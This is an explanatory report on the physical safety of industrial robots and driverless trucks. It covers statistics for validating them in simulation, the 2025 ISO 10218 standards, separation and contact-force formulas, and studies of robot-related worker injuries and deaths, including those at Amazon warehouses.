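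*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control machines, recommends that every report of simulated results state whether anyone ran matching real trials, and how many. A buyer could ask a robot vendor for the same information.

### Testing a whole fleet

Some warehouse problems come from traffic more than from how well any one robot works. NVIDIA's Mega blueprint is a template for testing fleets in a digital twin of the building, and KION is using it for the forklifts it is developing for GXO. The software that will direct the real fleet sends commands to simulated vehicles, and the simulator returns their positions and sensor readings. Engineers can double the number of orders or close an aisle to see where queues form.

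Congestion is a good subject for simulation because it depends mainly on layout, speed and the number of orders, so a twin can show it without simulating friction or grip precisely. Suppose each forklift takes 12 seconds to clear a crossing, so at most 300 can pass in an hour. At 200 an hour, the crossing is busy two-thirds of the time. At 290, it is almost never free, and one slow driver or dropped pallet causes a queue that takes a long time to clear.

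The danger at a blind corner depends mostly on geometry. If a loaded forklift needs two metres to stop, but a rack hides anyone coming out of a side aisle until the forklift is 1.5 metres away, the forklift can't stop in time. Software can check every corner in the building for this problem, and engineers can then lower the speed limit or move a rack. They still have to measure the stopping distance on a real forklift with a real load. Also, a pallet left at the end of an aisle creates a blind corner that isn't in the digital twin.

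A twin is less useful for predicting how many people the forklifts would hit, because the prediction depends on simulated workers who follow scripts. NVIDIA's account of the KION project gives no test results, so it doesn't show whether the queues and near misses in the twins match those in a real warehouse.

### How many clean hours are enough?

Engineers can also estimate a failure rate directly, by running the real robot and counting. The difficulty is that a short run without failures proves very little. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

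(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a robot with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in twenty.

The same rule works for hours of operation. To show that a robot has no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, its developers need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That failure rate is in the range that performance levels cover for safety functions.

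| Operation without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 65,000 hours, Agility's reported total for Digit | 46 per million hours |
| 250,000 hours, or 500 robots for 500 hours each | 12 per million hours |
| 3 million hours, or 500 robots for 6,000 hours each | 1 per million hours |

A robot working 16 hours a day takes slightly more than a year to reach 6,000 hours. One dangerous failure would raise the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. The first row assumes that Digit, which worked all its hours behind barriers, had no dangerous failures.

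The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent and that the robot stays the same. Five hundred robots running the same software in similar aisles may never encounter a situation in which they would all fail. If the developer retrains the policy every month, the old hours are no longer direct evidence about the new version, and a fleet of 500 would collect only about 250,000 hours on each version.

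Hours accumulate much faster in simulation. A simulator that runs 900,000 steps a second, with 50 steps for each second of the robot's time, simulates 3 million hours in a week. If the robot never fails in those hours, the rule gives an upper bound of one failure per million hours in the simulator. That bound applies to the factory only if dangerous failures are at least as common in the simulator as in reality, and nobody can confirm that without real data on those failures.

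### Saving real trials

Simulation can make a small number of real trials more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe one way to do this, which they tested on driving data and a four-legged robot:

1. Run n real trials.
2. Repeat each one in simulation under matching conditions.
3. Run k further simulated trials under other conditions drawn from the same range.
4. Use the extra simulated trials to correct for conditions in the real trials that were easier or harder than average.

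The estimate of the real success rate is

μ = F̄ − β·Ḡ_paired + β·Ḡ_extra

F̄ is the average real result, Ḡ_paired is the average of the matching simulated trials, and Ḡ_extra is the average of the additional simulated trials. β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot succeeds in 92% of the real trials. In simulation, it succeeds 95% of the time under the same conditions but only 90% of the time across the wider set, which suggests that the real trials were easier than average. With β = 1, the estimated success rate is 92 − 95 + 90 = 87%.

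With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ) = (Var(F) / n) · [ 1 − ρ² · k / (k + n) ]

Var(F) measures how much the real results vary, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in matching trials. With ρ = 0.9 and k much larger than n, the estimate's variance falls to about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of its value without simulation. About 190 real trials combined with simulation would give the same precision as 1,000 real trials alone.

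A ρ of 0.9 is harder to reach than the 0.9 reported for PolaRiS, because PolaRiS compares the average scores of different policies, while ρ depends on whether one policy does well and badly under the same conditions in simulation and on the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured ρ for a real arm that picked up about 120 different objects. It was 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 for another, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. That is less than the formula suggests, partly because they used a more cautious method that guarantees its error rate even with few trials.

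When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the second policy succeeded more often, but the correlation between simulated and real results fell to −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. This is discouraging for safety, because a robot nearly ready for use has few failures left for a simulator to predict.

The method doesn't help with a failure that the simulator can't produce. If a real robot sometimes fails to notice a worker lying under a conveyor, but no simulated worker ever lies down, the simulated results have no correlation with that failure, so running more simulated trials doesn't reduce the variance. The overall correlation can still be high. If a robot drops one box in 50 and hits a person once in a million attempts, almost all of the correlation comes from the dropped boxes. Luo and colleagues note that rare, severe outcomes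 and known failure modes need separate tests.

### Searching for rare failures

Developers can use simulation to search for rare failures rather than wait for them to happen. Google DeepMind's team did this with the Veo simulator by editing images of the robot's table to add hazards, such as a person's hand or a pair of scissors. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on what the robot did next. When told to quickly grab a red block, the simulated robot touched the hand beside the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop with the scissors still inside. The team repeated these scenes with props and a real robot, which made the same mistakes.

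A search like this can find failures that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for on a real robot, so developers can fix them before anyone gets hurt. But it doesn't give a failure rate, because the developers picked the scenes for being dangerous. Ten collisions in 100 hand-picked scenes could mean one collision a week in the warehouse or one a century.

To estimate a failure rate, developers have to know how common each scene is. With importance sampling, which Badithela and colleagues mention as a method from self-driving research, developers simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then give each one less weight. Suppose a worker steps out in front of a cart on one trip in 10,000, and the developers make it happen on one simulated trip in ten. Each simulated trip where the worker steps out then counts as one-thousandth of a trip. If 100,000 simulated trips produce 50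 such collisions, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one collision in 2 million trips. With ordinary sampling, 100,000 trips would most likely have produced no collisions.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on the "one in 10,000", which somebody has to measure by watching real workers. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the cart will hit people ten times as often as predicted. The simulated worker also has to step out the way real workers do, and the estimate leaves out every kind of accident the developers didn't think to simulate.

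## How are people protected from industrial robots?

Factories protect people near robots with measures such as fences, laser scanners and speed limits. These are simple enough that engineers can calculate how often they will fail, so factories don't wait for millions of accident-free hours before letting people work near a robot. In principle, these protections work the same way whether the robot follows a fixed program or a learned policy. However, they depend on assumptions about the robot's motion, and a policy can violate some of those assumptions.

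### The order of protection

Engineers work through protections in an order that comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. For a robot that stacks boxes on pallets, the steps might look like this:

1. Engineers list the tasks that bring people near the robot, such as cleaning it or freeing a jammed box, and estimate how likely each one is to hurt someone and how badly.
2. They remove hazards by design. They could choose a lighter arm, or move it away from a wall that it could crush someone against.
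3. They guard against the hazards that remain, for instance with a fence and a gate that stops the robot when it opens.
4. They warn and train people about whatever risk is left.

The order matters because an arm too weak to hurt anyone needs no guard or warning, while guards can break, and people can bypass them or forget warnings.

The first step has become more demanding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) counts 22 kinds of task that the current robot standard requires engineers to consider, up from 10 in the previous edition. The new ones include software integration and disposal. Engineers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing over a conveyor to avoid a long walk to the gate.

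### The 2025 robot standards

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots, and new editions of both parts came out in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the safeguards. Part 2 mostly concerns integrators, the companies that assemble these installations, but applies equally to a factory that does the work itself.

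ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages. The United States has adopted both parts as R15.06-2025, which the trade association A3 published in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). A third American part, for companies that use robots, followed in October. In the European Union, the new editions have counted as harmonised standards since September 2026, so following them helps a manufacturer show that it meets the law.

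Part 1 doesn't apply to robots made before it was published (ISO, 2025), so it covers none of the 4.2 million industrial robots that, according to ANSI, had been deployed worldwide by 2023.

The biggest change is that the standard now spells out its safety functions, which are control functions whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. Examples are a protective stop that halts the robot when someone opens the gate, a function that checks the robot's speed against a limit, and one that keeps its stopping distance below a set value. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, says that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. She led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

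The standard also has new cybersecurity requirements. Manufacturers and integrators must assess whether an attacker could make the robot dangerous, for example by switching off a safety function over the network. The standard also requires checksums on safety settings. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, so if someone changes a speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 metres per second, the code no longer matches.

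### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, another general machine standard, grades how reliably a safety function must work. The grade, or performance level (PL), depends mainly on the average rate of dangerous failures:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 100 |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 to 10 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 |
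| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 1 |
| PL e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 0.1 |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to do its job. For example, a relay's contacts might weld together, so the motors keep running when the gate opens. This can hurt someone only if they then walk through the gate, so the figures aren't injury rates. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, a PL d function would fail dangerously 0.6 to 6 times a year in total.

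Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of components, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. If one relay welds shut in a two-channel system, the second relay still cuts the power.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d with two channels. The new edition gives each safety function its own default. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the defaults include PL d for the protective stop and for the function that limits the robot to reduced speed, but only PL c for the emergency stop, presumably because the emergency stop is a backup that a person has to press, while the protective stop must work automatically every time. Designers can depart from a default if they do a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the list of defaults as informative, but ISO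 (2025) marks it as normative (binding) in the contents of Part 2.

Safety functions that depend on each other are usually only as reliable as the least reliable one. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the example of an arm whose protective stop reaches PL b, with a gripper whose stop reaches PL c. If the two must work together as one stop and their exact failure rates are unknown, the combination can't be rated above PL b.

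Ferraro and colleagues also point out that the new edition allows PL d without two channels if the failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single channel that tests itself could therefore be enough.

A performance level applies to a safety function and doesn't measure how well the robot does its task. A robot with a PL d protective stop might still drop every second box, and a policy's 99.9% task success rate doesn't establish a performance level. When a vendor advertises a "PL d robot", the buyer needs to ask which safety functions reach PL d.

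### Two classes of robot

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I robots must meet all three of these limits:

- The moving parts of the arm weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- The arm can't move faster than 0.25 metres per second.
- It can't press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

Safety functions on a Class I robot need only reach performance level (PL) b. Class II covers all other robots, whose safety functions generally need to reach PL d. Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 newtons is below the force at which pain began in any body part tested in the study behind the limit.

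The limits apply to what the arm can physically do, regardless of any restrictions set in software. A large arm is not Class I even if a learned policy moves it gently or a safety function caps its speed. A Class I arm can still be dangerous if its gripper holds a blade, so the integrator has to assess the whole installation whether or not the arm is Class I.

For the same reason, the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for light arms meant to work beside people. It refers instead to a "collaborative application", in which a robot and a person work in the same safeguarded space. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, and the same arm could carry either.

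### Where to put a light curtain

The guards in a robot cell don't have to be fences. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the robot stops when something interrupts one of them. The curtain has to stand far enough away that nobody can reach the robot before it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the distance as

S = K·T + C

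K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the robot has stopped. C allows for how far a hand gets through the curtain before a beam detects it. In millimetres, C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, sets the approach speed K at 2 metres per second for a reaching hand and 1.6 metres per second for a walking person. If the robot stops in 0.4 seconds and the light curtain detects objects 30 millimetres across, the curtain must be at least 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93 metres from the danger zone. If the calculated distance is more than half a metre, the standard allows engineers to use the walking speed instead, which reduces the minimum here to 0.77 metres.

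Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* confirms that both speeds are unchanged in the 2024 edition. The 2010 edition still applies because ISO 10218-2 cites it by date.

The formula has no term for the robot's speed because engineers measure S from the nearest point the robot can reach, so what the robot is doing inside that boundary doesn't matter.

### Speed and separation monitoring

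A fixed boundary around everything the robot can reach takes up a lot of floor, and it stops the robot even when the arm is at the far side of the cell. Speed and separation monitoring instead compares the distance between the person and the robot with the distance needed to stop in time. The formula used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and is now in a binding annex to ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as a sum:

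S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the example below, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react (T_r) and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop (T_s).

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
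| v_r·T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for reaching past the sensor's detection point, and for errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.20 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half the distance. Each extra tenth of a second the robot takes to brake evenly from the same speed adds 21 centimetres, 16 of them because the person keeps walking.

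The calculated distance depends heavily on the assumed approach speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* used 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, and called the resulting distance conservative. The standard walking speed would have added 18 centimetres.

People can approach a robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, but ISO (2010) excludes running, jumping and falling from its approach speeds. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the example needs to stop, so they would reach it while it was still moving.

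A common way to apply the method is with a laser scanner that has two fields. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an outer warning field, in which the robot slows steadily as a person comes closer, and an inner protective field, in which it stops. Slowing early helps because a slower robot needs less room. With the same brakes, the robot in the example would need only 0.51 metres at 0.25 metres per second.

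Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). If a is the robot's braking deceleration and A is the total of the allowances, then

v_max = √[ v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − A) ] − a·T_r − v_h

For the robot in the example, a is 3.33 m/s². The robot may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.09 metres away and at 0.52 metres per second when they are 0.70 metres away. It must have stopped by the time they are 0.36 metres away.

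Recalculating the distance continuously lets the robot work more of the time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a spherical stop zone around each section of its arm. The spheres grow as the robot speeds up, and the system recalculates them every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety interventions. A person can walk 16 centimetres between calculations, so engineers must include that interval in the reaction time.

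### Limiting the force of contact

Some jobs require people to work within arm's length of the robot. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch them, but limits how hard. The maximum speed at contact is

v = F / √(μk), with μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

- F is the highest force allowed on that part of the body.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, treated as a spring.
- m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.
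- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two.

The formula comes from the energy of the collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) shows that the energy that goes into squeezing the body is ½μv², and a spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit.

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. Brief contact, lasting less than half a second, may reach twice the force, or 280 newtons. With a robot of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kilograms, and

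v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

The robot in the separation example, at 1 metre per second, would be too fast.

That result applies to a broad, blunt surface. There is also a limit on pressure, which a narrow contact can exceed even when the total force is acceptable. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) works out a similar chest example with a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre. If the 10-kilogram robot touches the chest with one square centimetre of its gripper, its maximum speed falls to 0.54 metres per second, and with half a square centimetre it falls to 0.27.

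The robot also has to move more slowly if the person can't move away. If someone has their back against a rack, their chest doesn't recoil, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's 10 kilograms. With the 140-newton limit for sustained pressure, the maximum speed is 0.28 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit in such cases without changing the masses in the formula. The robot must also stop pushing after the impact, which the formula doesn't cover.

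### How good are the contact limits?

The force limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits leave a safety margin. But the volunteers don't represent every worker, and the study measured slow pressure, not blows. The doubled limit for brief contact is an extrapolation that Zanella and colleagues consider consistent with other experiments. The 2025 edition includes the same limits.

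The robot's effective mass is another approximation. The standard method adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms. The actual effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the approximation is often too high, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but in some poses it is too low and allows an unsafe speed.

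Because of such uncertainties, ISO 10218-2 now requires integrators to measure forces and pressures on the actual installation. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise costs, since integrators need special equipment and have to choose the most dangerous points to test. They suggest that simulation could help find those points. Simulation cannot yet adequately replace the measurements, because physics engines model contact inaccurately.

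A robot must slow to a safe speed before it touches anyone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that robots that stop when they detect a collision react too late to reduce the first peak of force much. The paper also notes that most contact-limiting methods assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. Combining contact limits with distance monitoring avoids this, because the robot can work fast while people are far away and slow to its contact speed as they approach.

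Keeping to the formula's speed limit doesn't make every contact acceptable. *Safe physical HRI* notes that ISO/TS 15066 rules out contact with the head while the robot is moving, and no such limit would make it safe for a robot to swing a knife near people.

### Mobile robots and driverless forklifts

If an integrator puts a robot arm on a cart, ISO 10218-2 applies to the arm but not to the hazards of the cart's travel. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including carts and forklifts. In the United States, R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, with or without an arm, and an older standard, B56.5, covers automatic guided vehicles.

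A fixed arm can only hurt people within its reach, but a driverless truck can hurt people anywhere it travels. ISO 3691-4 therefore concentrates on detecting people in the truck's path and braking before it hits them. The scanner's protective field has to extend further than the truck's stopping distance, which depends on speed, load and floor. Trucks usually switch to a longer field as they speed up. The cart in the earlier example had a simulated stopping distance of 0.45 metres but a real one of 0.79 metres. If engineers set its protective field from the simulated distance, the cart would hit people even though its scanner had detected them correctly.

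The standard's detection test uses two cylinders. One is 20 centimetres in diameter and 60 centimetres long, and lies across the truck's path like a person on the floor. The other is 7 centimetres in diameter and 40 centimetres tall, and stands upright like a leg. Both stay still, so the test doesn't show whether a truck would stop for someone who steps out from behind a rack.

Floor layout also matters, because a truck can pin someone against a rack without driving straight at them. ISO 3691-4 therefore calls for half a metre of clearance beside the truck's route. Narrower places count as hazard zones and have tighter restrictions, such as a lower speed. Areas open only to authorised staff can have different rules.

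The separation formula for arms can't be applied directly to vehicles, because people can approach vehicles from any side. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a calculation for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024).

### What the methods assume about the robot's motion

These methods require upper limits on the robot's reach, speed, stopping time and effective mass, but not a prediction of its path. This is encouraging for learned controllers, whose paths are hard to predict, as long as something other than the learned policy enforces the limits.

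*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the usual separation calculation assumes the robot moves at constant speed during the reaction time and then brakes evenly. But a policy might make the robot speed up during the reaction time. Suppose the robot in the example accelerates at 5 m/s² for the tenth of a second before it brakes. It reaches 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.45 seconds to stop, and the distance needed rises from 1.09 metres to 1.54. Engineers can avoid this error by basing the calculation on the highest speed that a safety function allows, instead of the robot's current speed, but the robot then has to keep further away from people or work more slowly.

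Stopping time also varies with the load and how far the arm is extended. For robots without a safety function that limits their stopping time or distance, Part 1 requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The results still apply if a policy moves the arm into an unusual pose, but not if the robot picks up something heavier than its rated load.

The contact formula depends on what the robot is holding. An integrator can measure the contact area and mass of a gripper that always holds the same plastic bin. If a vision-language-action model lets the robot pick up anything within reach, the gripper might hold a bin in one cycle and a screwdriver in the next, and the safe speed for the bin could be far too high for the screwdriver. The integrator then has to restrict what the robot may pick up or set the speed for the most dangerous object it could pick up.

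Fences and light curtains are designed for robots that stay in place. A walking robot can move towards the curtain, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* adds the robot's approach speed to the person's when calculating the safety distance, and restricts where the robot may walk. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so the researchers had to use the longest time they measured, and they don't claim that the resulting distance is certified.

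## How are workers hurt by robots, and how often?

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system was having problems. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind, and no one found his body for half an hour, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). His was the first robot-related death in the United States, but federal health officials seem not to have known about it. The CDC (1985), the US public health agency, described the death of a die-cast operator in 1984 as the country's first documented case.

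Record-keeping has improved since then. However, the main studies still miss cases, and none of them separates learned controllers from programmed ones.

### What the records count

Most of the figures come from four studies. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covers deaths found by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading each match. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses severe injury reports, which employers must file with the federal safety regulator OSHA after events such as an amputation or a hospital admission. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) draws on a search of insurance claims. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*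 covers accidents reported in South Korea.

| Study | Place and period | Count | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 involved stationary robots and 7 mobile ones |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso; mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet |
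| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 917 involved only medical care or no more than a week off work |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 355 were in manufacturing |

The totals depend on what counts as a robot. Layne's count of 41 deaths averages about 1.6 a year, but Layne's institute, NIOSH, had earlier counted 61 in a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths because the descriptions were often brief and the search terms didn't include words such as "manipulator". The Ohio figures are also too low. Most very large employers there insure themselves, so their workers' claims aren't in the data, and some injured workers never file a claim.

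Keyword searches also pick up cases that have nothing to do with robots. Searching for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* brings up the case of an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. It also brings up deaths too recent for Layne's study, including one in February 2024, when a robot arm crushed a worker's chest.

These counts can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many people worked near the robots or for how long. American deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories added robots at anything like that pace, deaths per robot fell considerably. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate rates because they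 lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. A fall in the number of people working near robots could also have reduced claims.

Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes research on American workplaces from 2005 to 2011 that linked an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. That figure covers injuries from all causes, so it doesn't measure how often robots hurt people.

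### Maintenance and entry into a live cell

Most deaths happen when someone approaches a robot to fix something. Of the 41 deaths that Layne found, 24 involved maintenance, and in 32 the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the person. The descriptions specify the maintenance task in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42% of the earlier deaths and 73% of the later ones, but the increase may be partly because the later descriptions are more detailed.

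A stopped robot may only be waiting for a signal, and someone fixing a problem with it can start it moving again. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. Another was struck by a robotic platform after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking the switch before anyone tries to fix a robot.

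Two workers killed by robots in the 1980s had crossed barriers meant to keep people away from the machines. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, jumped a fence instead of opening its gate, which would have cut the robot's power, and the arm crushed him. Posch writes that his colleagues didn't know how to turn the robot off. The American die-cast operator killed in 1984 had crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week course in robotics. The back of the robot pinned him against a fixed pole. According to CDC, neither he nor his co-workers seemed to have recognized the danger of being trapped there.

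These deaths mostly involved conventional robots, but they matter for learned ones too, because how well a robot does its task can affect safety even behind a fence. A robot that can handle a misplaced part may jam less often, so people have to enter its cell less often, while one that often drops things makes them enter more. Three failures a day add up to more than 1,000 a year, and if someone has to go in each time, they might skip the lockout on any of those entries.

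Less serious injuries have more varied causes. In Ohio, 58% of claims involved contact with objects or equipment, 21% involved overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine by hand, and 11% involved falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in at least 202 of the 1,076 cases. Temporary workers from staffing agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of which came from people working in manufacturing.

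Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as involving "collaborative" robot applications. This category covers jobs such as welding and material handling. Many of the claims date from before light arms designed to work beside people were common, and more than half don't show whether the robot was in a cage. The 76% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of injuries caused by such arms.

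### Faster work in robotic warehouses

A robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone, by speeding up the work that people still do. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that caused someone to miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones.

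Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse has s severe and n non-severe injuries per 100 workers, a robotic one would have 0.6s + 1.77n, based on these percentages. The total rises if n is more than about half of s. With three of each, for example, it would rise from 6 to 7.1, although severe injuries would fall from 3 to 1.8.

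The researchers tested whether the pace of work was responsible by looking at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. They combined three comparisons, of busy periods with ordinary ones, robotic warehouses with conventional ones, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures. They found an extra rise in sprains and strains at robotic warehouses during busy periods. Neither a general increase in injuries during busy periods nor a consistently higher rate of sprains at robotic warehouses would explain this alone, so the result supports the idea that faster work is at least part of the cause.

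George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting", but some described targets two to three times as high as at conventional sites. An earlier investigation by the news organization Reveal found a larger difference. Workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at conventional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones, Carrier Management (2020) reported.

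The evidence that pace plays a role is fairly good, but Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the results. Managers' decisions could also affect the injury counts, because a sprained wrist counts as severe if the worker stays home but as non-severe if a manager moves them to light duty. If robotic sites used light duty more often, they would seem to have fewer severe injuries.

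Different definitions of a serious injury also help explain why Reveal seemed to find the opposite. It reported that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to Engadget. The Senate HELP Committee, which investigated Amazon's warehouses, counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to modified duty. If Reveal used a similar definition, its count of serious injuries includes many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

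Amazon maintains that robots make its warehouses safer. It says its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, and injuries causing lost time in 2022. It gave no numbers, so outsiders can't check the size of the difference or whether the sites were comparable. In its report on 2025, Amazon reports six-year falls in its American warehouses of 39% for recordable injuries and 79% for lost-time injuries, but doesn't separate robotic sites from others. Strains, sprains and similar injuries make up more than half of the company's recordable injuries.

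The larger fall in lost-time injuries could mean that injuries have become milder, that injured workers are more often put on light duty, or both. The Nation (2024) cited an analysis by the worker advocacy group NELP that found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 Amazon warehouse workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry.

Critics and Amazon also disagree about how its injury rate compares with those of other companies. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put Amazon's rate of serious warehouse injuries in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers. Amazon had said an earlier comparison by the group was "based on incomplete data" because it left out large companies with similar operations that report under other industry codes. The group replied that it had used the code Amazon itself chooses, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says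 new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023).

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots worked in fenced areas, so better stopping or detection wouldn't have prevented most of these strains. A trained robot that never touches anyone could cause the same strains if it supplies goods faster than people can comfortably handle them.

### Lawsuits over Figure and FANUC robots

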